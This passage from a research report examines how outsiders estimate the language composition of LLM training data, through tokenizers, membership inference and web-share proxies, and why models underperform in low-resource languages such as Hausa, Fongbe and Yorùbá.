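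A tokenizer's training text can also differ from the model's in its mix of languages. Llama 2's tokenizer was trained on text estimated to be 31.7% non-English, but about 90% of the model's pretraining documents were in English. The first figure is a share of bytes and the second a share of documents, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. For Llama 3, Meta reported only that more than 5% of the pretraining data was not in English, compared with an estimated 48.5% of the text used to learn the tokenizer's added merges. A developer has good reason to train the tokenizer on a larger share of non-English text, because a tokenizer that splits Hindi efficiently makes the model cheaper to use in Hindi, even if the model trained on little Hindi.

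A tokenizer reused from an earlier model is also not a reliable guide to the language mix of the new model's training data. GPT-4 has a tokenizer that OpenAI first released with GPT-3.5, and several fully open models, including OLMo and Pythia, took theirs from an older model, GPT-NeoX. Outsiders also can't use this method when a company keeps its tokenizer secret, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

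### Newer methods

*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a tokenizer's vocabulary to estimate how common each token was in the training text. Tokens are numbered in the order they were created, so low numbers generally mean common strings. The researchers found that the relation between a token's number and its share of the text looks similar in tokenizers trained on English, French, Chinese and Japanese. They measure this relation on known text and use it to estimate each token's share of an unknown corpus. They then divide each token's share among the languages that use it and add up the results for each language.

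On an equal mix of English, French, Chinese and Japanese, Zhang and colleagues' estimates were off by about 3% of the true share on average. Hayase and colleagues' method was off by about 9%, overestimating English and French and underestimating Chinese and Japanese. That bias could help explain the low Chinese figure for GPT-4o, but it is far too small to explain it fully. Zhang and colleagues' estimates were also more accurate for the tokenizer of SmolLM, whose data is public, but that test covered the shares of web pages, synthetic text and code, not languages. Two of these researchers belong to the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, and their paper lists Qwen among the models whose undisclosed corpora prevent a direct check.

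*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) tests whether a particular dataset was part of a tokenizer's training text. A common string becomes a token whether or not the dataset was included, but a rare string becomes one only if it appears often enough in the training text. If a Yorùbá newspaper keeps mentioning a local politician, and the tokenizer has a token for that name, the newspaper may well have been included. To judge how surprising such tokens are, the researchers train 8 to 20 tokenizers of their own on known datasets. The test may be weak for small languages, because a newspaper's names could appear too rarely to become tokens even when the developer included every issue.

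In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimate the language mix from what a model writes rather than from its tokenizer. They have an open-weight model generate 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, then identify the language of each text. They tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2 by comparing the resulting ranking of languages with the one Meta disclosed. The rank correlations were 0.77 and 0.80, which means that roughly nine out of ten pairs of languages were in the right order. For fine-tuned versions of the same models, the correlations fell to 0.62 and 0.60, so the method suits models that have had only pretraining.

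An estimate can rank languages correctly and still get their shares wrong, and a sample of 100,000 generated texts is too small to measure rare languages. Even if a model wrote in each language in proportion to its share of the training data, a language with a 0.001% share would appear in the sample once on average and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. One mislabelled text could double its estimated share.

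### Testing whether a model trained on a given text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's words. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least likely words, because a text outside the training data is more likely to contain a few words with very low probabilities. If the average log probability of these words is above a threshold, the method classifies the text as part of the training data.

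Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

To calculate an AUC, researchers need texts that they know the model never trained on. The 2023 paper compared Wikipedia text written after the model's training with older text. But new articles mention new people and events, so a method can tell the groups apart by date. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets whose makers had guessed, after a model's release, which texts it had trained on. In all six, a simple program found strong differences between the two groups using only their words, without the model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) avoided the date problem by drawing both groups from the same corpus, and one method's AUC then varied between 0.4 and 0.7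 depending on the random sample.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful benchmark so far, tested 18 methods for detecting training text on OLMo 2, a fully open model. The researchers searched the whole training corpus to remove outside texts that overlapped with it heavily. They also matched the training and outside texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, until a program given only the words could distinguish them no better than chance. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, Zlib, which is among the simplest, scored only 0.59 on text from pretraining. When the researchers deliberately made the two groups differ again, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42.

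Pretraining text is hard to detect partly because models are trained on most of it only once, among trillions of other tokens. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) adds that texts from outside the corpus often share many phrases with texts inside it. A stronger test involves training many extra models, some with the text and some without, and comparing them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to a billion parameters this way in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The approach also requires training data similar to the developer's, which outsiders don't have.

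In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report one of the few multilingual tests. They applied eight methods to text in 25 languages, using models trained on the public corpus mC4. Average AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60, and no language differed much from English. All the texts contained email addresses, so ordinary prose might give different results. They also subtracted any score below 0.5 from 1, which makes the methods look slightly better than they are.

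Membership inference is harder in rare languages because a model that is bad at Yorùbá gives low probabilities to all Yorùbá text, including text it trained on. A threshold set on English would therefore label nearly all Yorùbá text as unseen. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) found that the right threshold also changes with the text's subject and the model's size. Setting a separate threshold for Yorùbá requires Yorùbá text that is certainly not in the corpus but otherwise similar, and there is little Yorùbá text of any kind. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without such a sample, nobody can know how often a test wrongly labels a text as seen.

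However, developers often repeat text in small languages, which makes it easier for a model to memorise. *Shared Path* (2025), which covers 95 languages, found that those with fewer training tokens tend to show more memorisation once the analysis accounts for similarities between languages. But in *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025) found that memorisation depended more on the stages of a model's training than on how much text a language has.

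Even a fairly good test would give a poor estimate of how much Yorùbá a corpus contains. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 Yorùbá web pages with a method that labels 60% of seen pages and 40% of unseen pages as seen, which is roughly how well the better methods do. If *m* is the true share of pages in the corpus, the share labelled as seen is:

0.6*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*)

The researcher can solve this for *m*. But if the method actually mislabels 45% of unseen Yorùbá pages instead of 40%, and the corpus contains none of the pages, the researcher will get *m* = 0.25 and wrongly conclude that the developer used a quarter of them.

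### Checking the common proxies

Because these methods are difficult or unreliable, most researchers use a proxy, usually a language's share of Common Crawl. Corpora with a known mix show how good that proxy is. The table compares the Common Crawl shares listed by Burkert and colleagues with the shares IBM disclosed for Granite 3.3. The last column is the Granite share divided by the Common Crawl share.

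| Language | Speakers (millions) | Common Crawl | Granite 3.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 80% | 1.9 |
| French | 310 | 4.61% | 2.3% | 0.50 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 1.5% | 0.30 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.19% | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 1.5% | 0.26 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 0.28% | 0.24 |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% | 0.20% | 0.24 |

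Common Crawl greatly understates the share of English, as it does for Llama 2. Takase and Honda estimate that the other open-weight models they examined are similarly skewed towards English. But among the other languages in the table, the ratios differ by only a factor of about two, so Common Crawl is a reasonable guide to their relative shares.

Estimating a corpus's language mix from web counts fails for languages that a developer treats differently. IBM's filter removed Russian, which has a large share of the web. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Chinese model family Ling 2.0, reports that multilingual text makes up 4% of the corpus and that about half of that text is in Romance languages. The developers found that lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could harm results in English and Chinese. Japanese has a larger share of Common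 Crawl than Spanish or French, so a web count would not have revealed that the developers favored Romance languages.

Estimates based on the amount of text on the web can understate a small language's share of the training data. Google's sampling for mT5 cut the ratio of English to Yorùbá from about 92,000:1 to about 31:1, so anyone who used the web ratio would have underestimated Yorùbá relative to English by a factor of about 3,000.

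A strong correlation between a proxy and test scores doesn't prove that the proxy measures training shares accurately. *ALEE* (2026), a test of models that turn sentences into numerical representations, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between scores and a language's share of CC-100, an older web corpus. But five of its 14 models are based on XLM-R, which was trained on CC-100, so for those models the proxy is close to the real training data. Richer languages also tend to have more web text and get more attention from developers. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their best-resourced group, above Czech and Indonesian, because the leading companies invest in them despite their lower share of the web.

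The size of a language's Wikipedia is a worse proxy. The original Llama was trained on Wikipedia in only 20 languages, all written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, which left out the large Japanese and Chinese editions. Cebuano has one of the largest editions, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.1% of the training data for one of the ten tokenizers they studied and 0.0% for the rest. The number of speakers is the least useful of the three proxies. Arabic has 37 times as many speakers as Czech, but Granite was trained on more Czech documents than Arabic ones.

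### Text that the proxies miss

All these proxies also leave out text that never appears on the public web. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports using private datasets and partnerships that can include publishers' unpublished archives. If a language has only one or two newspapers online, a single archive could contain more text in that language than the whole public web.

Scanned books are another source, and Anthropic has disclosed that it acquired physical texts for training. Hayase and colleagues used tokenizers to estimate how much of each tokenizer's training data came from books. Their estimates ranged from 7% to 26% across the tokenizers they studied, including 15.4% for GPT-2, whose corpus was supposed to be web pages. But all their book samples were in English, so the estimates can't show whether a company scanned any books in Yorùbá.

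People also write to chatbots in languages they seldom publish in. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations, depending on users' settings, but doesn't disclose their languages. It also used more than a million hours of audio, partly as transcripts. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to 9 billion words, more than all the Croatian text in FineWeb2. Transcripts could add a lot of text in languages that people mostly speak, if software can transcribe them.

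Synthetic text is the hardest part of a corpus for outsiders to estimate, because a company can generate as much as it wants. OpenAI's synthetic data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models. Takase and Honda's method could in principle detect a language that a company had boosted with synthetic text, because it samples the model's writing. But the method needs a downloadable model that has only been pretrained, and OpenAI has not released one for GPT-6 Astra.

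## Why the cause of a gap is hard to identify without the training data

Outsiders can measure a gap precisely and still not know what caused it, because they can only estimate how much text in a small language a company trained its model on. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra faced this problem in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (April 2026), a study of how much usable text chatbots could produce in Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers in West Africa, and in Fongbe, which has about 2 million in Benin.

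They wrote 150 prompts in English, 25 for each of six kinds of task: creative writing, practical texts such as letters and recipes, structured knowledge such as definitions, dialogue, changing the topic partway, and writing under constraints such as avoiding French words. They sent each prompt to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash once per language, for a total of 600 calls. They counted a reply as usable if it had at least 20 tokens and GlotLID, the language identifier used for FineWeb2, classified it as the right language.

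| | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Usable Hausa words per call | 154.6 | 25.0 |
| Usable Fongbe words per call | 57.2 | 1.4 |
| Replies recognised as Hausa | 100% | 89% |
| Replies recognised as Fongbe | 53% | 63% |
| Average length in Hausa | 155 words | 32 words |
| Average length in Fongbe | 119 words | 18 words |

GPT-4o Mini produced 6 times as many usable Hausa words as Gemini and 41 times as many Fongbe words. Adjovi and colleagues consider training data the most plausible reason for the differences both between the models and between the languages. They argue that if Gemini trained on proportionally less Hausa and Fongbe, that alone would explain its lower output. But neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the proportion of each language in its training data, so Adjovi and colleagues call the hypothesis "untestable with current information".

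The cap on reply length may also explain part of the gap, and this can be tested. Adjovi and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Burkert and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that reason before answering by default. If hidden reasoning counted towards the cap, it could have cut off most of Gemini's replies after a few words. This would fit the results for Hausa letters, recipes and news articles, where Gemini averaged 20 words and GPT-4o Mini averaged 205. It would not by itself explain why Gemini wrote even less in Fongbe. Anyone could repeat the calls with a higher cap, and the original GPT-4o Mini text cost less than ten cents to generate.

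The difference between Hausa and Fongbe is also uncertain, because no native speaker checked the replies. GlotLID labelled 24 of the texts meant to be in Fongbe as Yorùbá, and a text that mixes Fongbe with French can fail the language check even if its Fongbe is good. The study measures writing, so it gives no direct evidence about factual recall.

### Two causes behind one score

A simple calculation shows why a score can't separate scarce text from weak transfer. Let *N* be the number of times a model was exposed to a fact in Hausa and *N′* the number of times in English. Let *t* be the transfer rate, meaning the fraction of a Hausa exposure that one English exposure is worth. The effective number of exposures when someone asks in Hausa is:

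*E* = *N* + *tN′*

Two hypothetical models are each trained on data that contains a fact 1,000 times in English. Model A's data also contains it 50 times in Hausa, but the model transfers knowledge between languages poorly. Model B's data contains it only 10 times in Hausa, but the model transfers knowledge better.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures in Hausa (*N*) | 50 | 10 |
| Transfer rate (*t*) | 1% | 5% |
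| Effective exposures (*E*) | 60 | 60 |
| *E* after doubling the Hausa text | 110 | 70 |
| *E* after doubling the transfer rate | 70 | 110 |

Both models have 60 effective exposures, so they get the same score. Doubling the Hausa text gives Model A 50 more and Model B only 10 more. A person who sees only the scores has one equation, *N* + 1,000*t* = 60, with two unknowns, and any values of *N* and *t* that satisfy it fit equally well. If the developer of Model A disclosed that *N* is 50, an outsider who knew *E* and *N′* could calculate that *t* is 1%.

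Asking about facts that appear only in English also gives a second equation. *N* is then zero, so Model A has 10 effective exposures and Model B has 50. ECLeKTic is based on this idea. But a single overlooked Hausa page about the fact, repeated 40 times in training, would give Model A 50 effective exposures too, the same as Model B.

The linear form is a simplification, because early exposures raise accuracy more than later ones and the transfer rate varies between facts. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of *E*, doubling the Hausa text helps Model A about four times as much as Model B, not five times.

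### Seven explanations and how to tell them apart

Scarcity and transfer are only two of the possible causes. The table lists seven explanations for a gap that remains after researchers rule out errors in the test.

| Explanation | What limits the model | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | too little text in the language | models that differ only in how much of that text they trained on |
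| Quality | mislabelled, machine-translated or narrow text | equal amounts of good and bad text, with all else the same |
| Tokenization | words that break into many fragments | different tokenizers on the same training text |
| Transfer | facts that stay in the language that taught them | facts with a known number of exposures in each language |
| Shared capacity | other languages competing for the same parameters | the same text in the language, with and without the other languages |
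| Later training | chat training that weakens the language | the same model before and after that training |
| Intrinsic difficulty | a language that is harder for any model to learn | equal content in every language and a fair way to compare scores |

Only the test for later training is easy to run on models that others have built. Developers of open-weight models often release versions from before and after chat training. Chen and Jumelet compared these versions and showed that chat training lowered grammar scores. The other tests require researchers to know or control the training data, and most require training new models.

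Sharing a model's capacity with other languages can hurt or help a low-resource language. Shani and colleagues describe the "curse of multilinguality", a decline in performance per language as more languages share a model's parameters. But they also cite controlled experiments in which adding related languages improved results in low-resource languages, though it could lower them in high-resource ones. So removing the other languages in a test might raise or lower a low-resource language's scores.

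### Whether some languages are harder to learn

In their 2026 review, Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages "rarely reflect intrinsic modeling complexity". They attribute the gaps mainly to inefficient tokenizers and encodings, token counts that misstate how much content a model receives, and interference between dissimilar languages that share parameters.

Much of the evidence concerns word structure. Turkish is agglutinative, meaning it builds words from a chain of parts, each with its own meaning. For example, *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") combines the parts for "house", plural, "our" and "from". Spanish is fusional and often packs several meanings into one ending. Early studies found that models were worse at predicting text in languages with many word forms. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke et al., 2019) re-examined this with a larger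 set of languages and found that linguistic features did not significantly predict difficulty, but that vocabulary size and sentence length correlated with it.

The review relies partly on *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024). Arnett and Bergen compared 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, and found that word structure still predicted performance when the models had the same number of training tokens. In models whose makers had adjusted the amount of training text for each language's byte premium, the performance difference between agglutinative and fusional languages was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that unequal amounts of data had caused the difference.

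*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes that conclusion. The two sets of models also differed in their languages, tokenizers and training data, any of which could have shrunk the difference. The p-value was 7.7%, so if word structure had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance in about one of 13 repeats. This evidence is too weak to establish an effect, but it doesn't show that there is none.

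Poelman and colleagues also suggest why word structure might matter. In Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, a wider variety of tokens can follow a given token inside a word than in the 18 fusional languages they compared, which should make the next token harder to predict. They measured this variety in parallel text from the European Parliament, but have not yet shown that it causes the worse performance.

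Giving models the same content in every language is a more direct test. *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn* (Koplenig and Wolfer, 2023) used 5,000 Bible verses in 504 languages and 15,000 verses in 138 to train seven kinds of model, from simple statistical ones to small transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The study measured how quickly each model's predictions improved with more verses. The languages differed in difficulty, and those with more speakers tended to be harder.

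Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, also found that, across 2,069 languages, a language that was harder to predict in one collection of texts tended to be harder in others. Some languages therefore seem harder for models than others, at least for small models. The largest transformer in the Bible study had about 6.5 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model.

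These results count against the view that all languages are equally hard to learn, but intrinsic difficulty is still not a good explanation for the gaps in this report's examples. If widely spoken languages are harder, difficulty should make models worse at English relative to Fongbe, but models are better at English. Shani and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks sound for comparisons between very large and very small languages, but less secure for pairs such as Finnish and Spanish, which both have plenty of text.

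Shani and colleagues' conclusion also leaves the other explanations unresolved. They ask whether gaps come from intrinsic difficulty or design choices, and they count exposure to data as a design choice. But a developer who can repeat existing Fongbe text still can't train on text that nobody has written. Most of the research also measures how well models predict text, which is only indirectly related to whether models can recall a fact. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their review may underrepresent truly low-resource languages.

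### Two correlation studies

Because controlled tests are expensive, many researchers instead look for a property of languages that correlates with test scores. Burkert and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl. They had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian.

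These averages had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the Common Crawl share. The correlation was also 0.86 among the Indo-European languages alone and 0.84 among the rest, so it doesn't arise merely because related languages have similar scores. A linear fit to the logarithm of the share therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages (0.86² ≈ 0.74).

This supports the claim that models, on average, translate better in languages with more web text, but it doesn't establish why. The paper's summary calls the measure a language's share of pretraining data, but the researchers measured only its share of the public web. They also warn that a low score reflects both a model's weakness in a language and the difficulty of translating between that language and English.

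*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined tokenization instead. It used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that native speakers translated into 16 African languages. For each of ten models on each of five subjects, it compared accuracy in each language with the average number of tokens per word. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy tended to fall as tokens per word rose. The relation was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word.

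The link was weakest in Global Facts, the subject closest to factual recall. An extra token per word was associated with an average loss of 3.6 points there, compared with 13.5 in microeconomics, and none of the ten Global Facts results remained significant after the correction. The 50 comparisons also all use the same 16 languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experiments would be.

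Languages with little text also tend to have poor tokenization, so either cause could produce both the pattern Burkert and colleagues report and the one Lundin and colleagues report. A reader might blame scarce text after reading only the first study, or tokenizers after reading only the second. Lundin and colleagues say that they do not separate the two causes.

### Why correlations don't settle the cause

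Scarce text and inefficient tokenization occur together partly because scarcity causes the inefficiency. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares tokenizers on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The tokenizers use between 2.9 and 7.8 tokens per Bashkir word but only about 1.3 per English word. The paper attributes the problem to the shortage of Bashkir text. Agglutination can't explain the wide range, because the tokenizers differ much less in Turkish, which is also agglutinative. The Cyrillic alphabet can't explain it either, because all the tokenizers include it.

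It also reports that three models ranked in the same order by tokenization and by the quality of their results. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is very weak evidence that tokenization caused the difference in quality.

Researchers can try to separate the factors statistically by holding one fixed. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* reports a correlation of 0.455 between tokens per word and a model's loss of performance across 16 languages. The correlation fell to 0.100 after adjustment for the languages' resource classes, as defined by Joshi and colleagues. Tokenization may have little effect of its own, but 16 languages are too few to tell. Separating its effect from that of the amount of text requires languages with plenty of text and poor tokenization, or the reverse, which are uncommon.

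*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that a language's share of Common Crawl still matters when tokens per word are held fixed. But the study measures how strongly Qwen3-32B's internal activity reflects its usual character as an assistant, so the result may not apply to knowledge.

Errors in a proxy complicate such adjustments. If the errors are random, they weaken a correlation:

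observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the proxy and the real share

For example, if scores had a correlation of 0.95 with real training shares, and Common Crawl shares had a correlation of 0.90 with those same training shares, the observed correlation between scores and Common Crawl shares would be about 0.86. The true relation can thus be stronger than the published one. Researchers can count tokens per word exactly but can only estimate training shares, so a calculation that includes both can attribute to tokenization an effect of scarcity that the poor proxy failed to capture.

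Errors in estimating a model's training data from public text are often not random, because languages with more web text also tend to get more attention from developers. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the grammar of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections were among the best predictors of accuracy. A model can answer such questions without being able to read the language if linguists have described it in English, so Wikipedia size partly reflects how much people have written about a language as well as how much they have written in it.

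Comparing two models changes several factors at once. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ in their training text, tokenizer, later training and use of reasoning, and probably in size. Comparing two languages in one model keeps the model fixed, but the languages still differ in the amount and quality of their text, their tokenization and their similarity to English.

Some comparisons between languages within a single model show that the amount of text can't be the only cause. In Moskvina and colleagues' comprehension test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% in Italian and 75% in English, although English has far more text. The researchers suspect that tokenizers suit some languages better than others. In their statistical analysis, they measured a language's size by its number of speakers, so they couldn't test the role of text directly. Takase and Honda point out that models scored about 10 points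 lower in Russian than in English on MGSM, although Russian was the second most common language in Common Crawl. Errors in MGSM may account for some of that difference.

### How far a repeated correlation supports scarcity

A defender of the scarcity explanation can reply that the correlation appears on several benchmarks, so a flaw in one of them couldn't produce all of the results. *AfroBench* (2023), which covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, also finds that performance varies with how much text a language has. Arčon and colleagues cite a grammar test in 101 languages in which accuracy correlates strongly with a language's frequency in Common Crawl.

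The mechanism is also known. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted relevant documents from a training corpus, the model recalled the affected facts less often. Two of the rival explanations do little to weaken the case, because small languages seem to be intrinsically easier and bad tokenization is partly a result of scarcity. Together with the correlations, this evidence makes it very likely that scarce text is a major reason why models do worse in Fijian than in German.

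The argument from web share is much weaker for a particular language. Maltese has one of the lowest Common Crawl shares of the 29 languages in Burkert and colleagues' translation test, yet it scored about 0.74, much higher than that share alone would predict. They suggest that carefully prepared translations and public investment made up for the shortage of text, since Maltese is an official EU language.

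Scores in low-resource languages have also risen faster than the supply of text probably has. In the same test, the trend for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between models released in mid-2024 and mid-2026, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores in high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve. The comparison mixes different developers' models, so it can't show what caused the gains. But the amount of Quechua or Guarani on the web probably didn't grow enough in two years to explain them, which suggests that developers' methods and model size matter too.

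A correlation between a model's performance in a language and that language's share of the web also can't separate scarcity from a developer's choice. If a developer trains on languages in the same proportions as the web, its model will probably do worse in those with little text. The developer might have been able to narrow the gap by collecting archives or repeating the text a few more times, but the correlation would look the same whether or not those options were available.

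### Why the cause matters for policy

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and different people would have to carry it out.

| Main cause | Remedy | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Little text exists | pay for writing, digitise archives, transcribe radio | governments, publishers, foundations |
| The developer left text out | change the filters or the language mix | developers, under pressure from customers or regulators |
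| Poor-quality text | have speakers check samples and improve language identification | developers and language communities |
| Tokenization | build the tokenizer from a more even mix | developers, before training starts |
| Weak transfer | train models to link languages, or supply documents in another language | developers and companies that build on their models |
| Shared capacity | use a larger model or separate parameters for groups of languages | developers |
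| Later training | add chat examples in the language | developers and language communities |
| Intrinsic difficulty | provide more text than an easier language needs | developers and funders |
| A faulty test | correct the questions or the marking | researchers |

Shani and colleagues recommend several of these changes, including tokenizers that respect word structure. Developers control most of the remedies. A government can pay for new Hausa text, but it can't rebuild GPT-6 Astra's tokenizer or check whether OpenAI's filters would keep the text.

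A foundation that misdiagnoses the gap may fund the less effective remedy. In the models with 60 effective exposures, doubling the supply of Hausa text raises Model A to 110 but Model B only to 70. Funding research that doubles the transfer rate instead raises Model A to 70 and Model B to 110. Raising both the text and the transfer rate by half gives 90 in either model, so a funder who can't identify the cause may do best to divide the money. This assumes that raising either one by half costs half as much as doubling it, which may not be true. New text has to be paid for separately in each language, while a better training method could help many languages at once, if developers adopt it.

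## What experiments with known training data show

Researchers who train their own models know what text went into them. They can train two models that differ only in the amount of Hausa text, and if the results differ by more than chance, that text is the cause. Fully open models allow a weaker test, because outsiders can count what a model trained on but can't change it without paying for more training. Training is also expensive, so most models in controlled experiments are far smaller than the ones people use.

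### Text in other languages as a substitute

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models to test how far text in other languages can make up for scarce text. They trained 1,989 models on one language each, in 252 languages, using 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens where a language had that much. They then trained 8,454 models on the same text plus 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages, either similar to the first language or unlike it. Each language kept the same tokenizer throughout, so tokenization can't explain the results.

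Every language in the experiment, including English, had a version with only 1 million tokens. This separates the effect of the amount of text from that of everything else about a language, which tests of finished models can't do. More text led to better predictions. But with only 1 million tokens, models of different sizes did about equally well, so a larger model did not make up for a severe shortage of text.

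Chang and colleagues measured the effect of the added text by estimating how much text a one-language model of the same size would need to predict the language equally well.

| Parameters | Text in the language | Added text in other languages | Worth the same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 1 million tokens | 100 million, similar languages | 1.33 million |
| 45 million | 1 million tokens | 100 million, dissimilar languages | 1.22 million |
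| 45 million | 1 million tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | 1.22 million |
| 9 million | 1 million tokens | 100 million, similar languages | 1.12 million |
| 45 million | 1 billion tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | 370 million |
| 9 million | 1 billion tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | 120 million |

In the best case, adding 100 million tokens in similar languages helped as much as adding 330,000 tokens in the language itself, or about 1/300 as much text. For languages with a billion tokens of their own, models performed worse when they were also trained on other languages, as if 63% of the language's text had been removed for the larger models and 88% for the smaller ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited capacity, because larger models gained more from the added text and lost less. Commercial models have thousands of times as many parameters, so they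 probably lose much less.

### Word structure

Arnett and Bergen also used these one-language models. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, they tested two tokenizer-based explanations for the performance gap between agglutinative and fusional languages before attributing it to unequal amounts of data.

In a comparison of 22 languages, tokenizers cut words at the boundary between two meaningful parts 66% of the time in agglutinative languages and 53% in fusional ones. This contradicts the explanation that models predict agglutinative languages less well because tokenizers cut their words in the wrong places. Texts in agglutinative languages did come out 3.5% longer in tokens, but the number of tokens had no significant relation to how well a model predicted the language. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained a small part of the difference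 between the two groups.

The training texts still differed in how much content they held. In the models with text adjusted for the byte premium, the extra bytes some languages need to express the same content, the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages was no longer statistically significant. Average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was still higher in agglutinative languages (143.6) than in fusional ones (132.6).

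### A formula for borrowed text

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied how languages affect one another in larger models. They ran 774 training experiments on text from MADLAD, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their formula predicts a model's loss in a language from its number of parameters, *N*, and the effective amount of text, *D*:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

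*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and corpus were, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimate the other constants from their experiments. The effective amount of text is a weighted sum:

*D* = own text + *τ*₁ × text in language 1 + *τ*₂ × text in language 2 + … + *τ*ₒ × all other text

Each *τ* is the value of one token in another language relative to one token in the target language. The formula discounts repeated passes over the text before adding it up, much as the formula by Muennighoff and colleagues does.

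Suppose a small language has 1 billion tokens and the developer makes four passes, which are worth about 3.7 billion new tokens. The corpus also has 100 billion tokens in a related language with a weight of 0.05, and 900 billion in other languages with a weight of 0.002. These add 5 billion and 1.8 billion, so the effective amount is 10.5 billion. (The weights are invented for the example.)

The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on language mixes the researchers had held back, compared with 61% to 70% for earlier formulas. It explained only 66% when they gave all the other languages the same weight. So it matters which languages a model learns alongside a language with little text, as well as how much text they add.

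### Which languages help one another

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much one language helps another. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens in one language, then trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and another until it reached the same loss. If the other language neither helped nor hurt, the second model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them in the original language. The score, with tokens in billions, is:

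transfer score = (84 − tokens needed) / 42

A two-language model that needs only 63 billion tokens scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay helped each other, but most pairs hindered each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A.

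The studies disagree about which languages' text best helps a model learn another language. Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script mattered most, followed by belonging to the same language family. Chang and colleagues, who used much smaller models, found that similar grammar mattered most and shared vocabulary added little. The effects of script and grammar are hard to separate because languages that share a script often have similar grammar.

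Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, compared the effects of including English or Russian text when training models on Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well until they made up more than half of the training text, after which Russian was slightly better. A mix of both worked best. For a language with very little text, adding text from a close relative may therefore work better than adding English, if the relative has enough text.

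### How many languages fit in one model

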